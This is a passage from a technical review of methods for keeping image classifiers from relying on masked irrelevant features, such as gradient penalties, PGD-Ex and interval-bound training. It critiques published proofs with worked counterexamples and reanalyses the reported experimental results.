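where Θ means "of this order, up to constant factors". If that were true, the function could be insensitive to x₂ only if r were small, which requires long length scales.

The proof does not establish this. It derives lower bounds for several expressions and multiplies them by coefficients that depend on the labels and can be negative, but a negative coefficient turns a lower bound into an upper bound. It also assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance in x₂ to every training point, which excludes the most interesting case, a shift that starts at a training example. Finally, it treats the coefficients as constants when it averages over the length scales, although the coefficients depend on those scales.

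The positive lower bound on the change in output cannot hold in general. Reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of the fitted function, so a shift that used to raise the output now lowers it.

The underlying idea still holds, and a short calculation that is not in the paper supports it. The calculation uses a Gaussian process with a known length scale and a prior standard deviation of 1, conditioned first on the function's value at one training point and then also on a slope of zero there. If x₂ shifts by s length scales from that point, the posterior standard deviation is √(1 − e^(−s²)) with the value alone and √(1 − (1 + s²)e^(−s²)) with both.

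| Shift, in length scales | Uncertainty, value known | Uncertainty, value and zero slope known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The zero slope almost determines the output near the training point, but it has hardly any effect two length scales away. Removing a patch shifts the input a long way, so a zero slope at the patched image helps predict the output after removal only if the function is smooth over at least that distance.

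### Two-layer networks and a toy experiment

Proposition 2 is a similar claim about networks with one hidden layer, of the form f(x) = Σ_j v_j relu(w_j · x + b_j). According to the proposition, if the gradient on the masked features is zero at every training point, moving those features by Δx changes the output by an amount of order (‖v‖² + ‖W‖²)‖Δx‖, where v contains the output weights and W the hidden-layer weights. Weight decay penalises this sum of squares, so Heo and colleagues conclude that only strong weight decay keeps the change small.

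The proof shows that the change can be at most this large, but not that it is of this order. If a network has large weights on the relevant features and none on the masked ones, the change is zero. The upper limit comes entirely from the size of the weights, so it holds for every network of this form, whether or not its gradients are zero. Relu never enlarges a difference between two inputs, so the output can change by at most ‖v‖ · ‖W‖ · ‖Δx‖. For the clip network, this gives a limit of 40 when x moves from 1 to −1, while the actual change is 2.

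A two-dimensional experiment by Heo and colleagues is better evidence than either proof because it shows that the failure can occur in a trained network, not only in a constructed one. They trained a three-layer network on points whose label depended on horizontal position, and marked vertical position as irrelevant. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical close to the training points but curved between them, so moving a point straight up or down could change its predicted label. Adding strong weight decay (β = 1) straightened the boundary. Training with interval bounds gave nearly vertical boundaries without weight decay. The experiment used a single dataset, and its results are a set of pictures.

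If curvature is the problem, one could penalise it directly through the second derivatives. Ross's thesis traces this idea to 1993 and notes that it multiplies the computation needed for training by the number of input features, which is more than 150,000 for ImageNet. Random sampling can estimate the penalty with less computation. In a simple two-dimensional test in the thesis, the exact penalty produced flatter boundaries than a gradient penalty and gave more sensible results when it was very strong. R4's penalty over a neighbourhood of each training point serves a similar purpose.

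### Smoothing also weakens relevant features

A linear model shows how weight decay can shift reliance from a relevant feature to an irrelevant one, even with a gradient penalty. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both features equal the label (+1 or −1), only x₂ is irrelevant, and the loss is squared error with a gradient penalty of λ = 1. With weak weight decay (β = 0.1), the best weights are w₁ = 0.84 and w₂ = 0.08. With strong weight decay (β = 1), they are 0.40 and 0.20. The stronger decay cuts the response to the relevant feature by about half and more than doubles the response to the irrelevant one, because weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is smaller when the output is split between two features.

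The linear model does not need weight decay, because its slope is the same everywhere and the gradient penalty suffices. A non-linear network may need weight decay for smoothness, and then this drawback applies. Heo and colleagues point out that a separate length scale for each feature would avoid the conflict, but a neural network has no such setting. For a table with one irrelevant column, a developer could approximate it by decaying only the first-layer weights attached to that column. This does not work for photographs, because the same weights process a patch in one image and a lesion in another.

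The gradient penalty can also cause this over-smoothing by itself. On the half-image Decoy-MNIST, the median length of the masked gradient was 0.0023 for Heo and colleagues' best model with a gradient penalty and 6.7 for their best model trained with interval bounds. The median ratio of masked to relevant gradient was 0.26 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. Dividing the median length by the median ratio gives a rough estimate of the relevant gradient's length, about 0.009 with the gradient penalty and about 130 with interval bounds. The penalised model therefore responds very weakly to both the decoy and the digit.

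Part of that difference may be a harmless effect of scale, but other results make real over-smoothing more likely. Heo and colleagues mapped the important pixels in three Plant images. The penalised model used only a small part of the leaf, while the model trained with interval bounds used a wider area. The penalty also lowered ordinary accuracy on Salient ImageNet by about eight points.

### How much of the benefit comes from weight decay?

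Ghitu and colleagues found by accident how much weight decay matters. They expected accuracy to fall as they reduced the share of training examples that had masks, but worst-group and average accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay.

They then varied the share of masks and the strength of weight decay together. On the corner-patch Decoy-MNIST, four methods, including the gradient penalty, lost accuracy when weight decay moved away from its original value, but the share of masks made no difference to any of them. The accuracy of Cert-R4, the version of R4 that uses interval bounds, varied little with weight decay and collapsed only when there were no masks. The researchers suggest that weight decay may be what actually controls reliance on irrelevant features in many earlier methods, or is at least indispensable to them.

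The headline worst-group accuracy on this dataset is 22.4% for the untreated model and 85.4% with the gradient penalty, but the untreated model had no weight decay. If the penalised model's accuracy stays the same as the number of masks falls to zero, weight decay alone accounts for most of the gain. The results lack a comparison with an untreated model that has the same weight decay.

Heo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They chose their untreated model's weight decay by its accuracy on validation images with mismatched decoys, but that model still reached only 15.1% accuracy, compared with 72.5% with the penalty. Weight decay alone was evidently not enough, although they may have tried a narrower range of values for the untreated model than for the penalised one. Their decoy also fills half the image, so each finding could be correct for its own dataset.

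The results on Decoy-DERM are less clear. Most methods became slightly less accurate with fewer masks. With the gradient penalty, alone or combined with interval-bound training, accuracy varied little with either the share of masks or weight decay. This suggests that the exact strength of weight decay matters little, though Ghitu and colleagues take it as a sign that weight decay plays a huge role in these methods.

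### Penalties on other explanations

Several researchers have kept the structure of the loss but replaced the gradient with another measure of importance. Rieger and colleagues' method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), splits the activity in each layer into a part due to the masked features and a remainder, and penalises the masked features' contribution to the output. Shao and colleagues (2021) used influence functions, which estimate how changes to the training data would alter the model. Heo and colleagues left Shao and colleagues' method out of their comparison because its code was not public.

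CDEP did poorly in Heo and colleagues' experiments. Its average accuracy on the half-image Decoy-MNIST was 14.5%, slightly below the untreated model. On Plant, its worst-group accuracy was 54.2%, about the same as without treatment, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. It did better on ISIC, reaching 60.9%, compared with 55.9% for the untreated model and 60.2% for the gradient penalty. Rieger and colleagues had found CDEP clearly better than the gradient penalty on ISIC. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to the network and the metrics. Rieger's team used a large network pretrained on ImageNet and reported F1 and AUC, while Heo's team trained a smaller one from scratch and reported worst-group accuracy. For Decoy-MNIST, Heo's team cites its harder version of the dataset. These explanations are plausible, but Heo's team did not test CDEP with a pretrained network.

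*Integrated gradients* should detect the clip shortcut. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the distance. For clip(10x, −1, 1) with a reference of 0, the path to x = 1 crosses the steep ramp, and the result is 1, which equals the change in output. In practice, a penalty on integrated gradients reached an average accuracy of only 26.7% on the half-image Decoy-MNIST, far below the plain gradient penalty. Ghitu and colleagues tried a milder change, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each image. This raised worst-group accuracy on ISIC from 63.0% to 64.6% and lowered it on Plant from 64.8% to 61.9%, but both differences were much smaller than the variation between runs.

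## How does training against perturbations of the irrelevant features work?

Masked perturbation training changes the irrelevant features of a training example, keeps its label, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. For an example x with label y and mask m, Heo and colleagues minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε ⊙ m), y)

where the maximum is over every perturbation ε whose entries all lie between −κ and κ. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the highest loss that any permitted change to the masked features can cause, and α sets its weight. Multiplying ε by the mask cancels any change to the relevant features. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.5 after the most damaging change, the total with α = 1 is about 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80.

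A model that ignores the masked features incurs no extra loss under this objective, but some models that use them can avoid it too. One example is the rule "harmless if the lesion looks harmless or there is a patch". If every harmless lesion in the training set looks harmless, changing the patch in a harmless image never alters the prediction, because the lesion alone determines it. The cancerous images have no patch, so their masks are all zeros and training never includes a cancerous image with a patch. The rule therefore incurs no extra loss at any radius, yet it would classify a cancer beside a patch as harmless. The gradient penalty has the same weakness. This problem does not arise on Decoy-MNIST, where every image has a decoy.

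The maximum is hard to calculate for a neural network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) points out that exact methods amount to exhaustive search in the worst case. Training would have to repeat that search at every step. Heo and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over random noise (Avg-Ex), the result of a short search (PGD-Ex) or a guaranteed upper bound (IBP-Ex).

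### Random noise: Avg-Ex

Avg-Ex draws several random perturbations from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, applies each to the masked features, and averages the resulting losses instead of taking the maximum. Normal noise is unbounded, so σ controls the size of the perturbations instead of a radius.

Singla and colleagues had already trained networks with noise on the irrelevant regions of Salient ImageNet. The networks overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on clean images, so the researchers left the noise out of a random share of batches, such as half of them. Heo and colleagues instead include the ordinary loss on the unaltered image in their objective for every example.

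The average loss over random changes can be low even when one particular change causes a high loss. In the made-up patch model from earlier, with σ = 0.3 and a harmless image that has a full patch, only about 5% of the draws weaken the patch enough to reverse the prediction, and the average loss is about 0.15. Removing the patch entirely gives a loss of 10.

### Adversarial search: PGD-Ex

PGD-Ex looks for the most damaging change with *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a standard way to construct adversarial examples. Despite the name, the search climbs the loss. The usual version for the ℓ∞ rule repeats three operations:

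1. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the masked features.
2. Move each masked feature by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a feature is now more than κ from its original value, move it back to the limit.

Heo and colleagues take seven such steps and then train the model on the resulting image as well as the original.

The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient moves a feature as far as a large one. This gives the search an advantage over a penalty on the local slope. In the patch model, the slope at a full patch is almost zero, but its sign still moves the search toward a weaker patch, where the loss is higher. With κ = 1 and steps of 0.2, the search removes the patch in five steps and reaches the loss of 10.

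The search only finds permitted perturbations, so the loss it reaches cannot exceed the true maximum. It can be lower, though, because the search may stop at a local maximum. Gowal and colleagues show an image of an eight that a network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts at a radius of 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify it as a two.

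More steps should bring the estimate closer to the maximum, but Heo and colleagues saw little gain beyond seven. With 25 steps, worst-group accuracy became unstable on ISIC and stayed about the same on Plant.

### Interval bounds: IBP-Ex

IBP-Ex approaches the maximum from above. Instead of trying individual perturbations, *interval bound propagation* calculates, for every unit in the network, a range that contains its value under every permitted perturbation. Gowal and colleagues used it to train networks against changes to all pixels, and Heo and colleagues adapted it to masks. The calculation stores each interval either as its two ends or as its centre c and half-width h, whichever is easier for the next operation:

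1. At the input, the centre is the original image. The half-width is κ for each masked feature and zero for each relevant one.
2. A linear layer Wx + b turns the centre into Wc + b and the half-width into |W|h, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
3. A relu layer turns the ends l and u into relu(l) and relu(u), because relu never decreases when its input rises. The interval from −1 to 3, for example, becomes the interval from 0 to 3.
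4. At the output, the calculation takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and computes the usual loss from these worst-case scores.

The linear layer uses the absolute values of the weights because each input can move in whichever direction is worse. If x₁ and x₂ can each move by up to 0.1 in either direction, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ can move by up to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

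The resulting loss is never lower than the true maximum. If the correct class still scores highest in the worst case, this proves that no change within the radius can alter the prediction. PGD cannot give such a proof. The bounds are also differentiable, so training can lower them by adjusting the weights as usual. According to Gowal and colleagues, computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, each of which produces one prediction.

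### Why the bounds can be too wide

An upper bound may be far above the true maximum, in which case training punishes a model for a weakness it does not have. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(x₁ + x₂) + relu(x₁ − x₂)

Let x₁ be relevant and equal to 1, and let x₂ be irrelevant and range from −1 to 1. The input to each relu is never negative, so the output is (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2 for every permitted x₂, which means the model already ignores x₂ within this range.

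IBP starts with the centre (1, 0) and the half-widths (0, 1). After the first linear layer, both units have centre 1 and half-width 1, so both intervals are [0, 2]. ReLU leaves them unchanged. Adding the two units gives centre 2 and half-width 2, so the final interval is [0, 4].

The interval for each hidden unit is exact, but the calculation ignores how the units depend on each other. When one unit is at 2, the other must be at 0, yet the interval for their sum is computed as if both could be at 0 or both at 2.

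Suppose this output is the score of the correct class, and the only other class always has a score of 1. The true loss is then 0.31 for every permitted x₂, but IBP-Ex trains on a worst-case score of 0, which gives a loss of 1.31. Training can reduce this loss by shrinking the weights on x₂. If they are ±w instead of ±1, with w between 0 and 1, the interval runs from 2 − 2w to 2 + 2w and is exact at w = 0. Shrinking the weights is unnecessary but harmless here, because the network ignores x₂ either way, but it is harmful when the same weights are needed for something else.

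The looseness can build up from layer to layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a square that a layer rotates by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long, although the rotation has not enlarged the square. Ten such layers would make the box 32 times as wide. This is one reason Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for small networks.

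Part of the looseness comes from bounding each class score separately, and is avoidable. Suppose two hidden units h₁ and h₂ both range from 0 to 2, and the class scores are h₁ + h₂ for the correct class and h₁ for the other. Separate bounds on the scores give a worst-case difference of 0 − 2 = −2, which would mean a wrong prediction. But the actual difference is h₂, which is never negative. Gowal and colleagues therefore bound the difference between scores directly. Heo and colleagues' formula for IBP-Ex uses separate bounds.

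Gowal and colleagues found that IBP gives loose bounds for an arbitrary network, but that networks trained with it adapt until the bounds are fairly tight. On MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, an exact solver proved their network correct on all but 8.05% of the test images.

### Raising the radius gradually

IBP training usually fails if it starts at the full radius, because the first bounds are too wide to be useful. Gowal and colleagues start with a radius of zero, where the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss, and slowly increase the radius to its target. Meanwhile, they lower the weight on the ordinary loss from 1 to 0.5 and raise the weight on the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.5.

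Training can fail if the radius increases too quickly. On MNIST, with a target radius of 0.4, Morawiecki and colleagues raised the radius 2.5 times as fast as Gowal's schedule, and training no longer converged. Adding a penalty on the width of the intervals in every layer made training stable again.

Heo and colleagues adopted the gradual schedule and usually chose the largest final radius at which training still converged. They describe α as falling from 1 to 0.5, which is probably left over from the first version of their paper, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), *Robust Learning from Explanations*, where α multiplies the ordinary loss and 1 − α the perturbation loss. In the published objective, α multiplies the perturbation loss, so a falling α would weaken the method as training went on.

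Increasing the radius slowly can also let the network learn a shortcut that is hard to remove later, because IBP-Ex is almost the same as ordinary training while the radius is close to zero. In the first version of their paper, Heo and colleagues gave this as the reason IBP-Ex did worse than PGD-Ex, and they added a gradient penalty to guide the early stage of training. The published version instead attributes the remaining reliance on the decoy to the large number of irrelevant features. Neither version reports an experiment that varies how fast the radius increases, which would help separate the two explanations.

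### Fixed and moving masks

If the mask marks the same features in every example, as it would for a table with one irrelevant column, a fully connected network can satisfy IBP-Ex by setting all the first-layer weights on those features to zero. Every interval after the first layer then has zero width, so the worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss. The network can still use the relevant features fully, because they have their own weights.

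Setting the weights on the irrelevant features to zero no longer works when the mask moves between examples. In Heo and colleagues' Decoy-MNIST, where the decoy switches sides, zero weights on the left half would remove the decoy in some images and the digit in others. A convolutional network cannot switch off one region in its first layer even if the mask never moves, because it applies the same small set of first-layer weights to every part of the image.

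The network then has to respond to a pixel in one image and not in another. Relu makes this possible because a unit outputs exactly zero whenever its whole input interval is negative. For example, relu(x₂ − 3) outputs zero for every x₂ between −1 and 1, but still responds in an image where x₂ is relevant and equals 4. Training has to find many such units, which is harder when the intervals are wide, because a unit whose input interval crosses zero can still have a nonzero output.

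Moving masks can even make the objective contradictory at a large radius. Suppose each input has a relevant number, equal to the label (+1 or −1), and an irrelevant number, equal to three times the label in training, and their positions vary. The input (1, 3) with a mask on the second number has the label +1, while (−3, −1) with a mask on the first has the label −1. At a radius of 4, a permitted change turns either one into (1, −1), so a model would have to give the same input both labels. Reversing the irrelevant number from 3 to −3 takes a radius of 6, and no model can be correct for every change permitted at that radius. The same conflict could arise in Decoy-MNIST, since a large enough perturbation can turn the decoy into another digit.

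### How large must the radius be?

If the radius is too small, training doesn't stop the model from using the shortcut. The clip model from the previous section, clip(10x, −1, 1), relies entirely on an irrelevant feature x, which is +1 or −1 in the training data. At x = 1, a perturbation of radius κ can lower x to 1 − κ. The output stays at 1 as long as x is at least 0.1, so a perturbation of radius below 0.9 doesn't change it. The prediction changes sign only if the radius is above 1.

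This holds for the exact maximum and therefore for PGD, which cannot exceed it. The IBP bound, however, depends on how the network computes the function. For the two-unit form relu(10x + 1) − relu(10x − 1) − 1 and κ = 0.5, the units have intervals [6, 16] and [4, 14], and the output interval is [−9, 11]. IBP-Ex would then push the weights down and might remove the shortcut, but only because its bound is loose. The same function can also be written as 1 − relu(2 − relu(10x + 1)), with the units in two successive layers. For this form, the interval calculation is exact at every radius up to 0.9, so the output interval is the single value 1 and the IBP loss is no higher than the ordinary loss.

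A larger radius helps only if the method can search it effectively. The gradient of the clip model at x = 1 is zero, so a PGD search that starts there has no direction to move in, even with a radius of 1.5. Starting from a random point within that radius partly solves this, since one start in five falls below x = 0.1 and leads to a wrong prediction. Real networks are rarely perfectly flat, and the sign step can follow even a slight slope.

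Heo and colleagues varied the radius of PGD-Ex on the half-image Decoy-MNIST:

| Radius | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 16.5% | 15.4% |
| 0.1 | 19.1% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 58.6% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 42.6% |

At a radius of 0.1 or less, the model is hardly better than an untreated one, which averages 15.1%. Between 2 and 4, the differences are within the variation between runs. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy reaches 12.9 points at a radius of 4. The paper's main comparison uses a radius of 3, which gave the lowest average accuracy of the three. The fall at a radius of 5 may come from the kind of contradiction described above or from a harder optimisation problem.

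On ISIC and Plant, by contrast, radii from 0.03 to 5 all gave similar results with seven steps. This is surprising if the benefit comes from training the model to withstand the removal of a patch, since a radius of 0.03 should be far too small for that. The accuracy measures may not capture the difference, or small perturbations may also smooth the model enough to help.

### Theorem 2 and coverage

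Heo and colleagues argue in their Theorem 2 that robust training can limit the effect of an irrelevant feature without smoothing the whole function. They use the same setting as in Theorem 1, a Gaussian process with a relevant feature x₁ and an irrelevant feature x₂. According to the theorem, a shift of δ in x₂ changes the output by at most

2C · r · δ_max · f_max

Here f_max is the largest value of the function, and r is the mean of 1/θ², which is small for smooth functions. C measures *coverage*. An input is covered if the trained model's loss there is below a small threshold. C is the largest distance along x₂ from any possible input to the nearest covered one. Good robust training makes C small, so the limit can be low even if r is not.

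The published proof first bounds the function's slope in x₂ by δ_max · f_max / θ², but this step is wrong. The slope is a sum over all the training points, and each term contains the distance from x to that point. The proof defines δ_max in terms of the distance to the nearest training point, which cannot bound the terms from points farther away.

A two-point example, which is not in the paper, shows the size of the error. Two training points have the same x₁, with outputs of 1 at x₂ = 0 and −1 at x₂ = 1, and the length scale is 1. Between them, no input is more than 0.5 from the nearest training point and the largest value of the function is 1, so the claimed limit on the slope is 0.5. But a Gaussian process fitted without noise passes through both points, so it falls by 2 over a distance of 1, and its slope must reach at least 2 in size somewhere between them.

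In the first version of the paper, Heo and colleagues defined δ_max through the farthest training point instead. That raises the limit in this example to 1, which is still too low. The other fault is that the terms in the sum can have opposite signs, so they may nearly cancel in the function but add up in its slope. A small function value therefore does not imply a gentle slope.

The definition of coverage also needs fixing, because it measures distance only along x₂ and so counts a covered input as close even if its x₁ is completely different. A loss below the threshold still allows the output to vary slightly among covered inputs, so the change need not be exactly zero even when C = 0.

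A weaker statement, again not from the paper, avoids these problems. Suppose the slope in x₂ never exceeds L, every input is within C of a covered input that differs from it only in x₂, and the output at covered inputs is within η of a target value that does not depend on x₂. Then changing x₂ alone changes the output by at most 2LC + 2η. This supports the main idea of Theorem 2, but smoothness still matters unless coverage is complete, in which case C is zero and the bound no longer depends on L.

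The IBP-Ex certificate applies only within the radius around each training example, although Heo and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that IBP-Ex pushes C very close to zero because its robustness is certified. In the clip model, training with a radius of 0.5 covers x from 0.5 to 1.5 for the positive class. The point x = −1 is 1.5 away from that range and L is 10, so the limit on the change is at least 30, while the actual change is 2. Ghitu and colleagues similarly argue that an ideal model should be insensitive to masked features over a moderate to large radius, not just a small one.

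### Search and bounds compared on skin images

PGD-Ex underestimates the worst case and IBP-Ex overestimates it, and theory alone does not determine which error is worse for training. The two methods have almost identical worst-group accuracies on ISIC, at 64.4% and 64.2%. Heo and colleagues therefore filled the patch in each harmless test image that had one with the patch's average colour, which made the area look roughly like skin.

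| Harmless ISIC images | With patch | Patch removed | Standard deviation after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-Ex | 99.0% | 62.2% | 17.0 |
| IBP-Ex | 98.5% | 81.6% | 16.5 |

PGD-Ex's accuracy fell by about 37 points and IBP-Ex's by about 17. Heo and colleagues conclude that IBP-Ex is more robust to removing the patch. They attribute this to IBP covering every combination of pixel values within the radius, while PGD can get stuck at a perturbation that is not the worst one.

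The evidence for a difference between the two methods is weak. Each average comes from three runs with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the gap of 19.4 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

The comparison also lacks an untreated model and one trained with the gradient penalty, so we cannot tell how much either perturbation method reduced reliance on the patch. When the patch is removed, PGD-Ex's accuracy is slightly lower than on harmless images that never had one (65.4%). Its high accuracy on patched images therefore seems to depend largely on the patch, although the uniform area left by the removal could also have confused the model.

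IBP-Ex has a clearer advantage in computing time. On ISIC, it took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the gradient penalty (2.3), while PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long. Most of PGD-Ex's computing time goes to the search, because each of the seven steps needs a forward pass and a gradient calculation before the model can train on the perturbed image. Adding a gradient penalty raised the figures to 3.5 for IBP-Ex and 7.0 for PGD-Ex.

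Heo and colleagues measured that IBP-Ex reduces run time by a factor of 2.2 compared with PGD-Ex, or about 3.3 after subtracting the time for ordinary training from both. In the text of the published paper, however, they claim a factor of ten. They also claim that IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty reduces run time threefold compared with PGD-Ex alone, but the measured factor is 1.4. The first version of the paper has the same run times and correctly states the factor of 1.4, without the tenfold claim.

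## What happens as the number of irrelevant features grows?

Heo and colleagues argue that perturbation training becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows, and that this is a reason to combine it with a gradient penalty. Their theoretical support is a proposition about a linear model trained with random noise. The result holds for noise, but in the same model the usual gradient penalty also has this weakness, while worst-case perturbation does not. If adversarial search and interval bounds also struggle with many irrelevant features, the cause must be specific to non-linear networks.

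### Many copies of the label

Proposition 1 concerns a regression task, in which the model predicts a number y. Each of the D irrelevant features exactly equals y in training. The single relevant feature equals y plus normal noise with variance 1/K, so a larger K makes it more reliable. With K = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A decoy of uniform colour is a reasonable analogue in images, since all its pixels carry the same information about the label.

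The model is a weighted sum of the features. Ordinary training would use only the irrelevant ones, because they predict y without error. Avg-Ex adds independent noise, here with variance 1, to each irrelevant feature. Suppose the weights sum to one, so that the prediction is right on average, and let W be the total weight on the irrelevant features. The best way to divide W is evenly, which gives each irrelevant feature a weight of W/D. Their noise then adds D × (W/D)² = W²/D to the average squared error, and the noise in the relevant feature adds (1 − W)²/K. Training minimises the sum:

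W²/D + (1 − W)²/K

The minimum is where W/D = (1 − W)/K, so W = D/(D + K). For K = 10, W is 0.09 with one irrelevant feature, 0.50 with 10, 0.91 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000.

This happens because independent noise averages out. With 1,000 noisy copies of y, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.03, a tenth of the noise in the relevant feature, so least squares puts nearly all the weight on the copies. But when a decoy changes colour, all its pixels change together. If every copy rises by 1, the model's output rises by 0.99, whereas the training noise moves it by only about 0.03.

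The proof leaves out the ordinary loss on the unaltered example, which Avg-Ex also includes. Here that loss is (1 − W)²/K, which falls as weight moves to the irrelevant features. With equal weight on both losses, W becomes 2D/(2D + K), or 0.17, 0.67, 0.95 and 0.995 for the same four values of D. The proof also treats all values of y as equally likely, which corresponds to assuming that the weights sum to one. This assumption matters less, because if y has a finite variance, all the weights shrink by the same factor and the irrelevant share stays the same.

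Stronger noise can compensate for a larger D. With noise of variance σ², the perturbed loss alone gives W = D/(D + σ²K), so σ must grow in proportion to √D to keep W constant. With K = 10 and D = 1,000, holding W at 0.1 takes a standard deviation of 30, which is 30 times the full range of a pixel value between 0 and 1. Adding the same random number to all the irrelevant features works much better, because the noise then can't average out. W becomes 1/(1 + σ²K), which is 0.09 for σ = 1 and K = 10, however many copies there are. For a uniform decoy, this means recolouring it at random.

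### Other methods in the same model

The calculations in this subsection are not from the paper. They use its data and its assumption that the weights sum to one, and differ only in the method.

In a linear model, the input gradient is the list of weights, so a squared gradient penalty of strength λ adds λ × D × (W/D)² = λW²/D to the loss, and the minimum is at W = D/(D + λK). The penalty is diluted in the same way as noise because, with squared error, independent noise of variance σ² has exactly the same average effect as a gradient penalty with λ = σ². Adding the penalty to Avg-Ex is then equivalent to using more noise. With σ² = λ = 1, K = 10 and D = 1,000, the combination still leaves W at 0.98. Proposition 1 therefore gives no reason to expect a gradient penalty to solve the problem it describes, unless λ grows with D.

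An adversary can change the output more than noise can because it can move all the copies in the same direction. How much more depends on how the perturbation is limited. Under an ℓ₂ limit with radius κ, an adversary that spreads the perturbation evenly over D features moves each one by κ/√D, which moves the output by κW/√D. Under an ℓ∞ limit with the same radius, it can move every feature by the full κ, so the output moves by κW regardless of D.

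Interval bound propagation gives exactly this ℓ∞ maximum for a linear model with a single output. PGD also reaches it, given enough steps, because each signed gradient step moves every feature toward its limit, unless PGD starts at a point with zero error, where the gradient of the squared loss is zero.

To find the best W under the ℓ∞ rule, note that the unperturbed error is normal with standard deviation (1 − W)/√K, and the adversary adds κW to its absolute value. For W between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is

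(1 − W)²/K + 2κW(1 − W)√(2/(πK)) + κ²W²

As W rises from zero, the first term initially falls at a rate of 2/K and the second rises at a rate of 2κ√(2/(πK)). The minimum is therefore at W = 0 when κ is at least √(π/(2K)), or about 0.40 for K = 10. It is at W = 1 when κ is below √(2/(πK)), or about 0.25. The model uses both kinds of feature only when the radius κ is between these values.

| Total irrelevant weight, K = 10 | D = 1 | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
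|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, σ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Squared gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Same random shift for all copies, σ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| ℓ₂ adversary, κ = 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ adversary, κ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ∞ adversary, κ = 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ℓ∞ adversary, κ = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All rows use the perturbed or penalised loss alone, as the proof does. Adding the ordinary loss with equal weight doubles the radius needed for W = 0, to about 0.79, but it still does not depend on D. The result also doesn't require the weights to sum to one. If y is normal with variance 1 and the weights are free, the perturbed loss alone removes the irrelevant features at a radius of √(π/(2(K + 1))), or 0.38.

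The required radius depends on how noisy the relevant feature is. It is about 0.13 for K = 100 and 1.25 for K = 1. When the relevant feature is noisy, the model loses more accuracy by giving up the shortcut, so it takes a larger perturbation to make the shortcut the worse choice.

The dilution also comes from squaring the gradient. If the penalty is instead on the sum of the absolute gradients, it adds λW to the loss and removes the irrelevant features once λ reaches 2/K, regardless of D.

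### The √k bound in the R4 paper

Ghitu and colleagues make a related claim about IBP-Ex in their own Proposition 2. They consider a linear model with k irrelevant features and define τ as the largest change in the output within the permitted neighbourhood. If w_m is the list of weights on the irrelevant features, the proposition states that

‖w_m‖ ≤ √k · τ/κ for IBP-Ex, and ‖w_m‖ ≤ τ for R4.

They conclude that adding irrelevant features weakens the guarantee for IBP-Ex but not the one for R4. Neither claim holds up under closer examination.

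The factor √k comes from a proof that moves one feature at a time. Moving feature i by κ changes the output by κ|w_i|, which is at most τ, so each weight is at most τ/κ in absolute value. The vector of all k weights can then have a length ‖w_m‖ of up to √k · τ/κ. But IBP-Ex moves all the irrelevant features at once, so the largest change is κ times the sum of the absolute weights. This change is also at most τ, and the sum is never smaller than ‖w_m‖, so ‖w_m‖ ≤ τ/κ, without the √k. Under the ℓ₂ rule, ‖w_m‖ = τ/κ.

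R4 limits the masked gradient, and its bound is guaranteed only if τ is that limit rather than the largest change in the output. In a linear model the masked gradient is w_m itself, so the bound then only restates the assumption. If τ is still the largest change in the output, the bound can be false. Suppose there are 100 irrelevant features with weights of 0.01 each, and κ is 0.01. Moving them all by up to κ changes the output by at most 0.01, so τ = 0.01, while ‖w_m‖ is 0.1. The corrected bound for IBP-Ex is 1 and the published one is 10, but the bound for R4 is 0.01, a tenth of the actual length.

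Dilution also weakens R4 in the model of Proposition 1. Its objective, as Ghitu and colleagues write it, penalises the unsquared length of the masked gradient, which adds λW/√D to the loss. The best W is then 1 − λK/(2√D), or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1 and K = 10, W is zero for up to 25 irrelevant features, but 0.50 for 100 and 0.84 for 1,000. R4 may still have advantages in networks, where the gradient varies from point to point, but this linear argument does not establish them.

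### Adversarial training and the lasso

Statisticians have studied the ℓ∞ adversary in linear regression in more depth, though without masks. The adversary may move every feature, and a feature is "irrelevant" if its true coefficient is zero. There are n training examples, and each label is a weighted sum of p features, with true coefficients β*, plus random noise.

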